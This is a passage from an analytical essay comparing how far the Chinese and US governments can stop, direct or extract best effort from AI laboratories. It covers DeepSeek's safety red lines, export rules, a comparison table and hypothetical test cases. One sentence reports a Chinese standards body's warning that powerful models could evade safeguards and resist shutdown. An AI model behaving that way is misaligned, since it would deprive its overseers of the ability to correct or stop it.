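No public evidence shows that the state asked for DeepSeek's policy. DeepSeek wrote that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement about frontier safety and on international discussion. The timing is circumstantial evidence of state influence. In September TC260, a Chinese committee that sets cybersecurity standards, published a new version of its AI safety framework, warning that the most powerful models could evade safeguards and resist shutdown. The Bulgarian site Actualno, in *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), calls DeepSeek's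 policy a direct result of this change in official thinking, but cites no document or witness. The export draft followed in October, and DeepSeek registered under it.

DeepSeek also had reasons of its own. The same outlet reports that Alibaba and Tencent had recently released advanced models with weakened hacking abilities, so DeepSeek may have followed its competitors. It could also earn more by keeping its best model on its own servers. An unnamed person quoted in South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* said the company was already testing for severe risks in 2025 without publishing the results. Other Chinese developers seldom publish such tests. Actualno cites an October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 3.6 percent of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

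The policy is poor evidence that China acts as one, because nobody knows whether DeepSeek and the state wanted different things. It would be better evidence if a model passed DeepSeek's own release tests and the company withheld it anyway.

### What would test each ability

| | China | United States | Event that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a firm | Strong at the border and over takeovers; weaker over prices and computing rented abroad | Strong over foreign sales; weak over releases at home | A laboratory finishes a model, and the government asks it not to release it |
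| Directing a firm | Firms often try what officials want, then return to what works better | Mostly through contracts; compulsory supply is untested for AI models | In China, a leading laboratory trains its flagship on Chinese chips while it can still get Nvidia's; in the United States, officials order a firm to supply a model without its usual limits |
| Getting best effort | Plausible when founders share the goal; little direct evidence | Several laboratories sell good models willingly, but can withdraw | The government asks several laboratories for urgent help with the same problem |

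A government's power to stop a release can be tested only when the laboratory badly wants to release the model. If Beijing refused permission for an important open model and DeepSeek published it anyway, China's power to stop firms would be weaker than the Manus case suggests. If an American laboratory held back a finished product at the president's legally unenforceable request, even though doing so hurt it badly, the United States would have more power to stop firms than its statutes suggest.

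Washington's November 2026 rule makes it harder to tell whether Beijing is directing Chinese laboratories. Those that now train on Huawei chips may do so because they cannot rent Nvidia's. If Washington relaxed the rule and a laboratory stayed with Huawei even though its models suffered somewhat, that would be stronger evidence of Beijing's influence. In the United States, a court would probably have to decide how far the Defense Production Act reaches, and even if the government won, it would get only the model that already exists.

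Best effort is hardest to measure because a firm can satisfy an order and still do mediocre work. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer rewards only the tasks it can measure, people put their effort into those and neglect the rest. A ministry can count chips bought, patents filed or models delivered by a deadline, but it has more trouble noticing that a laboratory has kept its best researcher on a consumer product.

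An emergency, such as hackers using AI to attack hospitals, could reveal more if each government asked its leading laboratories for help. Outsiders could compare how senior the assigned researchers were, whether the government got the firm's newest model, and whether engineers suggested defences that nobody had requested. If Chinese laboratories sent their best people as readily as they accepted the limits on H200 imports, the first view of fusion would gain a good deal of support. If they sent junior staff and a year-old model, Beijing's control over its firms would mostly be the power to block what they do.
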